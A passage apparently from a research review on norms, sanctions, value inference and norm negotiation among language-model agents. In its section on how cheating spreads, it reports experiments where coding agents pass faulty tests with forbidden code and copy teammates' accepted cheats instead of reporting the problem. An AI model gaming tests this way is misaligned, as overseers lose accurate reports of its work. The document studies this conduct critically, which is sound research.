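| Checked | Remove the accused if the verifier agrees | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Backfire | As above, but remove the reporter if the verifier disagrees | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Reputation | Call the verifier only when reliable enough agents complain | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
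| Escalating reputation | As above, with growing penalties for false reports | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Backfire did worse than chance among the chatbots because good agents sometimes make mistaken reports, and it expels them for it. The reputation schemes only reduce an agent's influence. If v of its reports proved valid and f false, its reliability is

(2 + v) ÷ (3 + v + f)

A new agent starts with a reliability of 2/3, and the platform calls the verifier once the reliabilities of an agent's accusers add up to 2/3. An agent with four valid and four false reports has a reliability of 6/11, or 0.55, so two such agents can trigger a check. Under the escalating scheme, the first false report counts as k reports, the second as 2k and so on. With k = 3, the same agent's reliability falls to 6/37, or 0.16, and it takes five such agents to trigger a check.

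Escalation also penalises honest agents. An honest agent with four valid reports and a single mistake falls from 0.75 to 0.60, so it can no longer trigger a check alone. If it is the only witness to a serious violation, nobody will investigate the violation.

The best scheme also depends on the offenders. When the researchers explicitly told chatbots to abuse the reporting system, Backfire scored 6.83 and escalating reputation only 1.83. Escalating reputation still came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and offender, so it is the safer choice for a platform that doesn't know which offenders it will face. But the agents in these simulations were either good or bad from the start, and none of them attacked the verifier. Another language model decided which agents had really violated a norm. Its verdicts matched those of a more expensive judge in 81% to 89% of cases, so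 the scores contain some error.

Removing an agent works even if the agent is indifferent to punishment, but milder sanctions work only if they change its behaviour, and they may not. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, simulated a town where agents running on Grok models could steal, throw punches and set fire to buildings. In one of their studies, the median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. A single agent, whose prompt encouraged crime, received 54 of the 57 sanctions, so this is mostly evidence about that agent.

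Punishment can enforce the wrong norm. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) recounts an experiment by Horiguchi and colleagues in which language-model agents learned to punish others that failed to punish cheats. When the prompts made the agents very bold and vengeful, nearly all of them cheated in two of ten runs, and agents that punished cheating were punished for disrupting order.

### How cheating spreads

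Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments on agents that see one another's work, with a total of 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it played. The agents faced faulty programming tests that only forbidden code could pass, and had instructions to report any task they could not complete. Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted" cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

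The 94% and 4% figures overstate the effect of seeing a cheat. They come from an experiment in which live teammates filled the shared record, so teams with an honest record may have had problems that invited less cheating. In a later experiment, Vaid planted the record and varied only the number of accepted cheats in it.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
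| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The effect is still very large, and a single example produces most of it. For gpt-5.6-luna, the model used in most of the experiments, part of the rise from 7% comes instead from the sentence telling agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests.

Vaid considers whether the label acts as permission or the cheat shows agents a method that works. There is evidence for both. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when Vaid added a note that an audit had overturned the acceptance, without changing the code in the record. But when an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated. Rejecting a cheat while leaving it visible therefore gives limited protection. Vaid did not test whether deleting it would work better.

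Early warnings reduced cheating. With one unlabelled cheat in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That number fell to 12 after one honest agent's warning in the team chat, and to 2 after two warnings. Once the record had labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite a warning. A similar note placed in the record rather than in the chat made almost no difference.

Agents also continued cheating on new problems. After seeing a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. Among fresh agents given only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated, so most of the increase disappeared without the earlier conversation.

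To study larger groups, Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours. On one problem, the share of cheats grew from 11% to 30% over four rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. On another problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, even with the planted cheater present. Whether a cheat spreads evidently depends a good deal on the task, but two tasks are too few to show how.

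Cheating had become a norm, by the 90% criterion that Woodgate and colleagues use, among the agents that saw an accepted cheat, even though every agent's instructions forbade it. Counting what most agents do can identify a custom, but not what anyone may legitimately expect of them.

### What a test in isolation misses

When tested alone, gpt-5.6-luna rarely cheats, but predicting a team's behaviour from that result would have been badly wrong. Individual agents still matter, because Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test every time it saw an accepted cheat, and a team of such agents would probably have resisted the first cheater.

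Most of Vaid's experiments tested one live agent at a time, with planted work from imaginary teammates. The absence of apparent teammates in developers' tests is therefore a bigger problem than the practice of judging agents individually. A developer could easily add bad examples, approving labels and misleading messages to an ordinary test. This would show how an agent responds to a cheat, but measuring how often a first cheat arises or how far it spreads requires a whole population of agents.

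The results of even a good social test may not transfer to another setting. Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found that an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheating far more often than GPT-5.5 did. A buyer who relied on either ranking to choose a supplier could be disappointed.

### From simulated agents to people

When the simulated agents are the ones a company will deploy, they don't have to resemble people. The simulation is a product test, and the main doubt is whether the simulated environment is realistic. Claims about a hospital or a library are harder to support because people are part of the system.

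The berry-gathering simulation shows what follows from its assumptions about health, berries and rewards. It can help test whether a maximin rule can work at all, but it provides no evidence about how human gatherers would behave. Language-model agents look more like people because they learned from human text, and Vaid's results resemble findings that people break rules more readily after seeing others do so. But the causes may differ, since a programmer who copies a colleague's trick may fear looking slow, while a model may just be continuing a pattern in its prompt.

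In other respects, simulated agents behave less like people. Research on people finds that the certainty of getting caught deters crime more than the severity of the punishment. In the simulated town, more certain proof was associated with less crime among some agents, but sanctions had no observable effect on the agents that received them. Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude that the human findings carried over only in part. Models may also recognise a standard experiment. *In Search of Machine Normativity* points out that an agent told it is playing a "public goods game" was probably trained on text about such games, so its choices may reflect that text.

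Chance adds further uncertainty. Hyland-Wood and colleagues found large differences between runs with identical rules, so a single run of a simulated society is weak evidence. More runs will show how much the results vary, but they can't correct a wrong assumption about people, because every run repeats it. In the marketing simulation, language models played the customers as well as the sellers, so finding out whether real customers would reward the same misleading posts requires evidence from real customers. Likewise, a hospital that wants to know how often its physicians would break a new norm needs evidence from physicians.

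## Finding out what stakeholders value

In the Times Square example, Harold's privacy had a weight of 4 because the researchers who wrote the example chose that number. An agent serving a real Harold would have to find out how much he values privacy, and whether privacy is the right name for what he wants to protect. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, an overview of Enrico Liscio's doctoral research, divides this work into three tasks:

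- *identification*: which values matter in this setting?
- *estimation*: how does each person rank them?
- *aggregation*: which ranking should represent the whole group?

An early mistake affects everything after it, because an agent cannot give weight to a value that nobody has listed.

### Identifying the values that matter

General lists of values, such as the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's, are meant to apply everywhere, which makes them vague in any particular setting. On social media, for example, "privacy" could mean being left alone or controlling who collects one's data. *Axies* (Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, 2021) describes a way for a small group of people to draw up a list of values for one setting from opinions that members of the public have written about it.

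1. Each annotator works alone, reading one opinion at a time and asking what value lies behind it. The annotator can then add a value to a personal list, with a name and some keywords.
2. A program chooses the next opinion. It represents every opinion and value as a vector of 768 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. It then picks the opinion that is least like anything the group has read or the annotator has listed. After a comment about loneliness, the next might be about the economy.
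3. The annotator stops when new opinions no longer change the list.
4. The group combines its lists. The program presents the most similar pair of values first, and the group merges them, rewords them or keeps them apart.
5. The group writes a goal for each value. For "economic prosperity" during the Covid-19 pandemic, the goal was being able to afford what you need.

Two groups of three researchers tried this on 59,461 Dutch opinions about lifting Covid restrictions and 3,221 about local energy policy. Each researcher spent a little over an hour reading per topic, and each group then spent about two hours combining its lists into one of 9 to 14 values. Two graduate students with a background in policy rated the Covid values as much more useful for Covid decisions than for energy decisions, and the reverse for the energy values. Another 52 people, recruited online, rated the clarity of the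 values at an average of 4.41 out of 5 for Covid and 4.11 for energy. They found some values hard to tell apart, scoring 14% of the Covid pairs and 23% of the energy pairs below 3.

Liscio and colleagues also call the lists consistent, because every value in one group's list overlapped with at least one in the other's. But they counted any overlap above zero, so two values could count as overlapping if people had attached both to just one of the 100 opinions in the test. One group listed "fairness" as an energy value, while the other split much the same concern into "equal opportunities" and "regional benefits". A method that adds up losses over values, as Elessar does, could count that concern twice if it used the second list.

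In a longer study, Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues (2022) found that people could label opinions more easily with values from Axies than with Schwartz's. The 2021 experiments had no group working without the program, so we can't tell from them how much the language processing helped. A list of values based on written opinions represents only the people who wrote them.

### The case against asking people directly

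Once there is a list of values, the simplest way to estimate how someone ranks them is to ask. Murukannaiah and colleagues expect asking to be futile. Five values can be ranked in 120 ways in each context, and a person's ranking may also depend on the values of the people around them. But their main evidence is an experiment on whether people do what they say they would.

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, first asked students about ten imaginary dilemmas like the trolley problem. One to two weeks later, 192 of the students came to a laboratory one at a time and saw two cages wired to an electroshock machine. The experimenter told each student that five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to shock a single mouse instead. No mouse was actually shocked. Another 83 students only read about the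 mice and said what they would do.

| | Imagined mice | Real mice |
|---|---|---|
| Let the five mice be shocked | 34% | 16% |
| Link with answers to the ten dilemmas (odds ratio; 1 means no link) | 2.14 | 1.35 |
| Statistically significant link? | Yes | No |

Students who had favoured the greater good in the ten dilemmas were more likely to say they would press the button, but not significantly more likely to press it. They did, however, report less doubt and discomfort about their decision.

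This evidence is weaker than it looks. The reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 2.7 for the link with real behaviour. That range includes 2.14, the figure for imagined mice, so the link might be just as strong for real ones. Two other psychologists, Evans and Brandt, tested the difference between the two links and found it was not significant. Bostyn and Roets (2019) replied that the study was too small for that test, and called it "far from conclusive". Timing could also explain part of the difference, because the students with imagined mice answered straight after the ten dilemmas. On average, the students were 55% certain that no shock would come, although leaving out the most sceptical did not change the results.

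A later experiment by Bostyn's group, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, used people instead of mice. Its 794 participants chose whether to let two volunteers receive a real, painful shock or to shock a third volunteer instead. This time, answers to imaginary dilemmas predicted behaviour "moderately", according to the paper, but Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*.

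These results are a good reason not to program an agent from somebody's answers to trolley problems. They apply much less to ordinary questions, such as whether Frank wants his mother to know he is in a bar, because people have made such choices before and can remember them. Elessar used answers to ordinary questions like this one for its simulated society.

### Learning from what people do

Murukannaiah and colleagues want agents to learn from what their users choose, whether users approve of what the agent does, and how other people sanction it. They present this as a research problem and do not offer an algorithm.

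Choices are hard to interpret because different value rankings can lead to the same choice. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who installs solar panels, perhaps for the environment or to save money. Suppose the panels also spoil the look of her old roof, and she always chooses the option that serves her highest-ranked value, moving to the next value only if the options tie. Later, she chooses between a cheap electricity tariff and a greener one.

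| Her ranking | Buys the panels? | Takes the cheap tariff? |
|---|---|---|
| Money, environment, looks | Yes | Yes |
| Money, looks, environment | Yes | Yes |
| Environment, money, looks | Yes | No |
| Environment, looks, money | Yes | No |
| Looks, money, environment | No | Yes |
| Looks, environment, money | No | No |

Buying the panels fits four of the six rankings. An agent that assumed she was an environmentalist might sign her up for the greener tariff when she only wanted lower bills. If she takes the cheap tariff, two rankings remain, and only a choice between the environment and looks, at equal cost, would show which is hers. If she sometimes makes mistakes, even the rankings marked "No" remain possible.

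Approval gives an agent evidence about actions that its user might never have taken. If Charlie, who is visually impaired, tells his agent to stop sending pictures of his surroundings to his friends, the agent learns that something was wrong, but not whether he objected to the loss of privacy or only to a blurred picture. His objection also comes after his friends have seen the picture.

Sanctions are mainly evidence about the people who impose them. When a neighbour in the library scowls at a ringing phone, the agent learns that the neighbour wants quiet, which it needs to know to consider other people. It also learns about its user from how he responds to the scowls. If he keeps the phone on for family calls anyway, he presumably cares more about those calls than about the neighbour's opinion.

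Past behaviour can also be a poor guide to future behaviour. In the experiment with human volunteers, they faced the same choice twice, and about a third switched, mostly to share the pain more fairly. Bostyn reports that knowing someone's first decision did not help predict the second. An agent that had watched only the first choice, and was weighing total harm against a rule not to cause harm, could not have represented this concern for fairness. The researchers discovered that concern by asking participants for their reasons.

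### Combining choices with reasons

Liscio, Siebert and colleagues therefore use both. Their data come from the energy survey in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân, in which 1,376 people each divided 100 points among six policies. Of these, 876 gave a reason for at least one choice. Annotators had labelled the reasons with values, and the study used the five most common values.

To estimate a person's ranking of values from points alone, a program first needs a list of the values relevant to each policy. Liscio and colleagues counted a value as relevant to a policy if at least 20 of the reasons given for that policy mentioned the value. A value's score for a person is the sum of the points that person gave to the policies it is relevant to.

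The main correction uses the person's stated reasons. If someone's reason for a policy mentions one value, but their points rank an unmentioned value higher, the program stops counting the unmentioned value for that policy. For example, suppose a resident gives 60 points to letting the municipality take the lead, because somebody has to take charge, and the other 40 to generating energy at a few large sites, because that spares the landscape.

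| Value | Score from points | Score after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 100 | 40 |
| Nature and landscape | 100 | 40 |
| Leadership | 60 | 60 |
| Cooperation | 60 | 60 |
| Self-determination | 60 | 60 |

The correction rightly moves leadership up, but it also ranks cooperation and self-determination, which she never mentioned, above the landscape, which she did mention. Liscio and colleagues' full method adds two more steps, but in this example they only break ties, so the landscape stays fourth. Counting only the values she mentioned for each policy would work better here. Leadership would get 60, the landscape 40 and the other values 0.

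To test the methods, two evaluators read participants' choices and reasons and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. Where the evaluators agreed, the full method matched them 2.64 times as often as points alone did. This is partly because points alone were a weak baseline. They ranked cost-effectiveness first, or tied for first, for everybody, because it was relevant to all six policies. Counting how often each person's reasons mentioned a value, without using the points, worked almost as well as the full method.

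The evaluators' judgments are also a weak standard. They agreed on only 122 of the 269 comparisons they both judged, and nobody asked the participants whether the rankings were right.

This approach gives priority to what people say, which is in some tension with the 2020 agenda. That agenda, which two of the same researchers helped to write, proposed that agents learn from what people do "as opposed to what they say". Liscio and colleagues justify their approach with the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that valuing something involves treating it as a reason when deciding what to do. If so, people's values should show up in the reasons they give. But people can also invent respectable reasons afterwards, and the study could not detect this. It also did not compare reasons with real behaviour, because participants only gave points to policies in a survey, which did not commit them to anything.

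### Asking people when the two disagree

When someone's points and reasons suggest different rankings, either the program has misread the reasons or the person is inconsistent. Liscio and colleagues propose asking the person, who could correct a misreading or, if there was none, think again and perhaps change the choice or add a reason. In a related paper, Liscio (2023) argues that computation alone cannot reveal people's values, because much of their thinking about values is implicit and they need help to become aware of it.

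Most people will answer only a few questions, so the program has to choose whom to ask. It uses a language model to label each person's reasons with values, then measures the distance between the ranking based on those labels and the ranking based on points. With five values, this distance runs from 0 for identical rankings to 20 for opposite ones. The program checks its labels with the people whose distances are largest, and retrains the model on their answers.

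Liscio and colleagues simulated this by using the annotators' labels as the answers. The strategy did no better than choosing people at random. One problem was that it tended to choose people who had written very little. If someone mentions none of the five values, the ranking based on their reasons is a five-way tie, which is at a distance of 10 from any ranking without ties. The average distance was 8, so mentioning no values was counted as an unusually large disagreement. A program could avoid this by counting only pairs of values that the two rankings put in opposite orders.

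The simulation tested whether corrected labels improve the model. It could not test the more interesting part of the proposal, which is whether people understand their own values better after noticing a conflict between their choices and their reasons.

### Combining the rankings of a group

Even if every person's ranking is known accurately, the group's ranking depends on the ethical posture used to combine them. Suppose nine of ten residents rank money first, then looks, then the environment, and the tenth ranks them in reverse. A utilitarian could choose the ranking with the fewest total disagreements over pairs of values. This is the majority's ranking, which differs from the tenth resident's on all three pairs. A maximin approach would minimise the largest number of disagreements any resident has. It could choose looks, then money, then the environment, which differs from the tenth resident's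 ranking on two pairs and from everyone else's on one. This reduces the tenth resident's disagreements from 3 to 2 but raises the total from 3 to 11.

The group's ranking can also go out of date. *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) proposes aligning norms and values partly by influencing the values of a system's members. This may be harmless, as when a library persuades its visitors to care about quiet. But if an operator shapes people's values before measuring them, a good match between those values and the norms is no longer evidence that the norms suit the people.

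### Drafting requirements without stakeholders

Consulting people takes time, and developers often give ethics a low priority. *Multi-Agent LLMs as Ethics Advocates for AI based Systems* (Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed, 2025) therefore tries having language models write the first draft of the requirements. Its system, MALEA, needs only a short description of the planned software and uses four agents, all running on Gemini 1.5 Flash. The requirements engineer agent writes a draft, the quality inspector agent checks it for vague or overloaded requirements, and the ethics advocate agent checks it for problems with transparency, fairness and data. The engineer agent revises the draft after each critique, for at most two rounds, and a documentation assistant agent prints the result.

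Yamani and colleagues tested MALEA on a detector of fake Arabic reviews and an app that translates Saudi Sign Language. For each system, they spent about half an hour interviewing one researcher who had worked on it, using cards with ethical topics. They checked how many of the researcher's requirements MALEA covered, and compared MALEA with a single prompt to the same model. The "extras" are relevant requirements that neither the researcher nor the other method produced.

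| | Researcher's requirements | Covered by single prompt | Covered by MALEA | Extras, single prompt | Extras, MALEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | 8 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Sign language | 13 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 12 |
| Both | 21 | 14 | 14 | 5 | 16 |

MALEA and the single prompt each covered 67% of the requirements overall, counting each requirement once. Yamani and colleagues report 81% for MALEA and 75% for the single prompt because they counted a requirement once for every line of the draft that matched it, but only once if the draft missed it.

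MALEA's main advantage is the extra requirements it added, such as a plan for responding to incidents and a way for users to opt out. It also made vague requirements specific, such as by requiring an answer to appeals within 72 hours. That makes a requirement easier to test, but no stakeholder chose 72 hours. Elsewhere MALEA left a placeholder for people to fill in, which seems better when a number involves a moral judgement.

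Both methods missed requirements that depended on knowing the project, such as the requirement that the system ignore expressions whose meaning differs between Arabic dialects. The single prompt produced a requirement for training videos of women wearing hijabs and niqabs, but not when Yamani and colleagues repeated the prompt, and MALEA's draft didn't include it. They analysed only one run per method for each system, so another run could have changed the totals.

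We also learn little from the comparison about the people these systems affect. The interviewed researchers were developers, not deaf signers or shoppers whose honest reviews the detector might delete. A draft could therefore cover every requirement on a researcher's list and still leave out what matters most to users. Yamani and colleagues say that MALEA does not replace stakeholders, and warn that companies could use such tools for "ethics-washing", which means looking responsible without consulting anyone.

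Stakeholders who have never heard of a draft have not consented to it, even if it happens to match everyone's values. This is true whether consent is a choice or the communication of one. A physician who correctly guesses that a patient would agree to share her records must still ask her. Showing stakeholders the finished draft would let them object, but the smart home showed that approving a specification does not make it safe. It would be more useful to show them the draft early, as a list of questions, and ask what is missing. One requirement that both MALEA and the single prompt left out of the sign-language app was that everyone whose data the developers collect must sign a consent form.

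## Negotiating the norms of a system

Stakeholders can understand one another's values and still want incompatible norms. For example, a hospital may want to keep patients' records closed to protect privacy, while a government agency wants to read them for national security. A designer could score every possible norm for both sides and apply a principle such as maximin, but that requires a common scale for their values. Negotiation doesn't need one because each side only has to judge whether an offer is good enough by its own standards.

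### What people ask for and why

Interest-based negotiation separates people's demands from their reasons for making them. Suppose the agency demands a patient's entire record because it needs to know whether she was in the hospital on the day of an attack. The hospital could answer that question without releasing the record. If the two had argued only about how much of the record to release, they could easily have missed this solution.

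Murukannaiah and colleagues conclude that satisfying the goals we attribute to people is better than giving them what they explicitly ask for. This is risky if nobody checks those goals with them, because a negotiator who is sure of what the other side really wants may be wrong.

In value-based negotiation, the underlying interests are values. The 2020 agenda proposed it for stakeholders whose requirements conflict but whose value preferences are similar. The hospital and the agency are a harder case because they rank privacy and national security in opposite order.

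### Taking turns

Most of this work uses the alternating-offers protocol, which Ariel Rubinstein was the first to analyse, according to *Alternating-offers bargaining in one-to-many and many-to-many settings*. One party makes an offer, and the other accepts it, makes a counteroffer or walks away. They take turns until one of them accepts or leaves, or time runs out.

*Alternating Offers Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* (Aydoğan, Festen and colleagues, 2017) extended the alternating offers protocol to more than two parties. Suppose the first of three parties makes an offer and the second replies with a different one. If the third and the first both accept the second party's offer, it becomes the agreement. Everyone has to accept, so each party has a veto.

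They also tried a protocol in which all the parties make offers and then vote on each one. In simulations with three parties and a three-minute limit, taking turns produced a higher total utility than voting in all ten scenarios. Voting took so much time that the agents completed about 3,000 rounds instead of 15,000, so the time limit may explain the result.

### How Nova revises an offer

Aydoğan and colleagues built Nova, whose name stands for "norms and values", to negotiate the norms of a system by alternating offers. Each offer is a set of norms, although the sets in their experiment contained only one norm each. A Nova agent answers an offer by revising it in one or more of three ways:

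- An *actor revision* changes who the norm applies to, for instance from the whole agency to a single officer.
- A *proposition revision* changes the condition or the action, for instance by allowing access only if there is a national security case.
- A *type revision* changes the type of norm, for instance from an authorization to a prohibition.

The agent has to know which changes help its user. For example, a hospital that cares about privacy wants an authorization to read records to cover fewer people and situations, because it demotes privacy, and wants a prohibition to cover more, because it promotes privacy. Nova looks up such facts in an ontology, a structured vocabulary that records, for example, that an officer is a more specific role than the agency. The parties share the names of roles, conditions and values, but each keeps its preferences private.

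One of the paper's examples wrongly describes an authorization to access *or* share records as stronger than an authorization to access them. Under the paper's definition it is weaker, because accessing the records satisfies both norms, while sharing them satisfies only the first. An agent that followed the definition and wanted a stronger authorization would ask to access *and* share the records.

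To score a revision, the agent adds the weights of the values that the revision serves better and subtracts the weights of those it serves worse. The weights are at least 0 and sum to 1. Suppose the hospital gives privacy a weight of 0.7 and national security 0.3. Narrowing an authorization from the agency to one officer improves privacy and weakens national security, so its score is

0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4

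If the agency has the opposite weights, the same revision scores −0.4 for it. Each agent considers only revisions with a positive score, which Nova calls improving steps.

The score does not depend on how much a value gains or loses. Turning an authorization into a complete ban scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, the same as narrowing access to one officer, although the ban changes far more.

### Four turns between the hospital and the agency

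The agent arranges possible offers in a *norm-value graph*. The other side's first offer is the starting point, and each improving step leads to an offer the agent likes better. An offer's depth is the number of steps on the longest route to it, and its score is the total along the highest-scoring route.

Aydoğan and colleagues illustrate a negotiation with four offers. The last two columns apply the weights above to a small graph with two roles (agency and officer), two conditions (always, or only if there is a case) and two types of norm (authorization and prohibition).

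| Turn | Offer | Depth for the hospital | Score for the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agency | The agency may access records | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Hospital | The agency must not access records | 5 | 2.0 |
| 3. Agency | The agency may access records if there is a case | 1 | 0.4 |
| 4. Hospital | An officer may access records if there is a case | 2 | 0.8 |

The hospital could get from the first offer to the ban with a single type revision, but the longest route has five steps: adding the condition, narrowing access to an officer, turning the authorization into a prohibition, extending the prohibition to the whole agency and removing the condition. At 0.4 per step, the ban scores 2.0. If the vocabulary included a department between the agency and the officer, the longest route would have seven steps and the same ban would score 2.8. The scores therefore depend partly on how finely the roles are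 divided.

The agency's second offer restores the authorization it wants but adds a condition as a concession. The hospital keeps the condition and narrows access to one officer, which produces a norm that neither side proposed at the start.

### When to concede and when to accept

A Nova agent is meant to open with its best offer and concede as the deadline approaches. At each turn, it calculates a target depth and finds the highest-scoring offers at that depth. If several tie, it picks the one most similar to the other side's latest offer. This is sensible because it may please the other side without lowering the agent's own score.

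The paper prints the target depth as

maximum depth × current time ÷ deadline

This rises with time, although the text says that the target falls. The intended rule is presumably

maximum depth × (deadline − current time) ÷ deadline

The printed formula would also work if "current time" meant the time remaining. The next table applies both versions to the small graph, with a deadline of five minutes.

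| Minutes elapsed | Target depth as printed | Intended target depth | Hospital's offer under the intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | The agency must not access records |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | The same ban, but only for officers or only if there is a case |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | An officer must not access records if there is a case |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | An officer may access records if there is a case |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | The agency may access records if there is a case, or an officer may always do so |
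| 5 | 5 | 0 | The agency may access records |

An agent accepts an offer that scores at least as high as the one it would make next. After three minutes, the hospital would reject the agency's request for conditional access, because the request scores 0.4 and the hospital's own next offer scores 0.8. A minute later, it would accept. Under the printed formula, the hospital would accept the agency's opening demand at once, because its own first offer would be identical. Negotiations in the experiment lasted about nine rounds, so the software presumably used the intended rule.

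The offer after two minutes makes little sense. It forbids access when there is a national security case, when access is easiest to justify, and does not cover other times. The revision rules place it halfway between a ban and an authorization because they track only how much a norm restricts. A larger graph might contain a better norm at the same depth.

Nova's rule is a simple version of a strategy that Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, in *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents*, described in 1998. Leaving aside a constant for the opening offer, their agent has conceded the following share of its range by time t:

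(t ÷ deadline)^(1/β)

With β = 1, the agent concedes at a steady rate, as Nova does. With β = 0.1, it has conceded only 0.1% by half-time and makes most of its concessions near the end. With β = 10, it has conceded 93% by half-time. The choice of curve is mostly a matter of judgement. *Optimal Negotiation Decision Functions in Time Sensitive Domains* criticises strategies of this type for making "largely unfounded choices" about how much to concede.

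Nova's acceptance rule also has a drawback. It compares the current offer only with the agent's own next one, so the agent never considers what the other side might offer later. Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker, in *Effective Acceptance Conditions in Real time Automated Negotiation*, explain that a negotiator who accepts now may miss a better offer, but may get no agreement at all by waiting too long.

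A more important difference is that Faratin and colleagues give each agent a reservation value, the worst result it will accept, whereas Nova concedes until its target depth reaches 0, which is the other side's first demand. An agency that made an extreme demand and refused to move for five minutes would get everything it had asked for.

### What the experiment found

Aydoğan and colleagues tested Nova on 16 computer science students, who played the agency while a program played the hospital. In the "challenging" setting, seven students had to obtain unrestricted access. In the "concession" setting, the other nine could settle for access by one officer in national security cases. Each student negotiated once with Nova and once with a baseline program, which also began with its best offer but conceded one step per turn regardless of the time left.

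| Average | Challenging: Nova | Challenging: baseline | Concession: Nova | Concession: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social welfare (0 to 1) | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Rounds | 8.71 | 11 | 8.56 | 9.78 |
| Rating of the agreement (0 to 10) | 6.43 | 3.71 | 7.78 | 4.56 |
| Collaboration (1 to 7) | 4.50 | 3.21 | 4.78 | 3.33 |
| Transparency (1 to 7) | 4.86 | 4.71 | 4.78 | 4.00 |

The difference in social welfare, which is the average of the two sides' scores, was not statistically significant at the 5% level in either setting (p = 0.08 and p = 0.09), nor was the difference in rounds (p = 0.27 and p = 0.37). The students rated their agreements with Nova significantly higher only in the concession setting. The same was true of collaboration and transparency, though those results were right on the threshold for significance.

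The abstract nevertheless says that Nova "reaches better agreements (with small p-value and large effect size) faster". The effect on welfare was large, but with so few students it could be due to chance, and the evidence for "faster" is even weaker. The abstract's claims about collaboration and transparency are more cautious, limiting the significant results to "particular settings".

"Better" is doubtful for another reason. Aydoğan and colleagues attribute the baseline's low welfare to the three students in each setting who failed to reach any agreement with it. If each failure counts as 0, the baseline's successful negotiations averaged 0.28 × 7 ÷ 4 = 0.49 in the challenging setting and 0.33 × 9 ÷ 6 = 0.50 in the concession setting, which matches Nova's figures. Nova seems to have reached more agreements rather than better ones. We would expect this if the two sides want opposite things,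 because one side's gain is then the other's loss and the average stays about the same.

Nova may have reached more agreements because it speeds up its concessions to fit the deadline, whereas the baseline concedes step by step and could run out of time while still conceding. Both programs ranked offers by depth in a norm-value graph, so the experiment compared two ways of conceding and did not test whether reasoning about values leads to better norms than another approach.

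The design has two further weaknesses. According to the instructions, every student faced Nova first and the baseline second, so boredom or practice could have affected the comparison. The students also negotiated for values assigned to them, and a real official who cared about national security, or a real patient, might have judged the agreements differently.

### Negotiating goals and sanctions first

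An earlier approach deals with a question that Nova leaves out, which is whether anyone will comply with the agreed norm. Boella, Caire and van der Torre (2008), in *Norm negotiation in online multi-player games*, take their example from EverQuest, an online game in which nearly 200 players joined forces to kill a monster that the game's owner, Sony, had meant to be unkillable. Their protocol for organising such an attack has four steps:

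1. The agents announce their goals and what they are able to do.
2. They negotiate a shared goal, which must include something that each of them wants.
3. They negotiate who must do what, and the sanctions for failing to do it.
4. Each agent accepts the norm publicly and names the goal that it achieves for that agent.

In the example, three negotiators each prefer a different attack, but none can carry out the one they prefer. They agree to carry out one another's instead. The first will throw stones, which the third wants. The second will show the monster a picture, which the first wants, and the third will try to scare it to death, which the second wants. The hospital and the agency could not make such an exchange because they were negotiating over a single norm on which their interests were opposed.

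Boella and colleagues also require the norm to be stable, meaning that no agent would rather break it if the others comply. Nova has no sanctions and no stability test, so its agents could agree on a norm that an officer would then break. Boella and colleagues let players rank their goals from "essential" to "possible", but they do not explain how players should choose their offers or use the ranking when they bargain. So when Aydoğan and colleagues say that earlier norm negotiation left out both preferences and bidding strategies, they are right about the strategies here but not the preferences.

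The two approaches also treat privacy differently. Nova's agents keep their preferences to themselves, while the players must reveal their goals. To save time, one player can declare that everyone shares a goal, and the others count as agreeing unless they press a button marked "Not me!". This may be acceptable for agreeing to attack a monster, but it would be a poor way to obtain patients' consent, since a patient who stays silent may not have heard the question.

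### Is an agreed norm an ethical one?

Agreement does carry some moral weight. If the hospital freely accepts a norm, it has less reason to complain about the burdens the norm places on it. The parties also know their own circumstances better than an outside designer would. Aydoğan and colleagues claim that all agents participate equally in Nova's negotiations, which, if true, would also count in favour of the results.

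Patients have no agent in either the paper's opening example or its experiment, although the negotiation is about their records. In the opening example, the hospital's legal department speaks for privacy, and its administration cares most about safety. In the experiment, there is no legal department, and the administration defends privacy instead.

The students' instructions took even less account of patients. The agency's least preferred condition for access was the patient's consent. Students in the concession setting learned that they could not offer consent or a warrant, and those in the challenging setting had to win access without needing either, so no student could succeed by agreeing to ask the patient first. The instructions also ranked permission to modify records above permission to read them, so letting the agency alter a patient's medical history would have counted as a better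 result for the agency than letting it only read that history.

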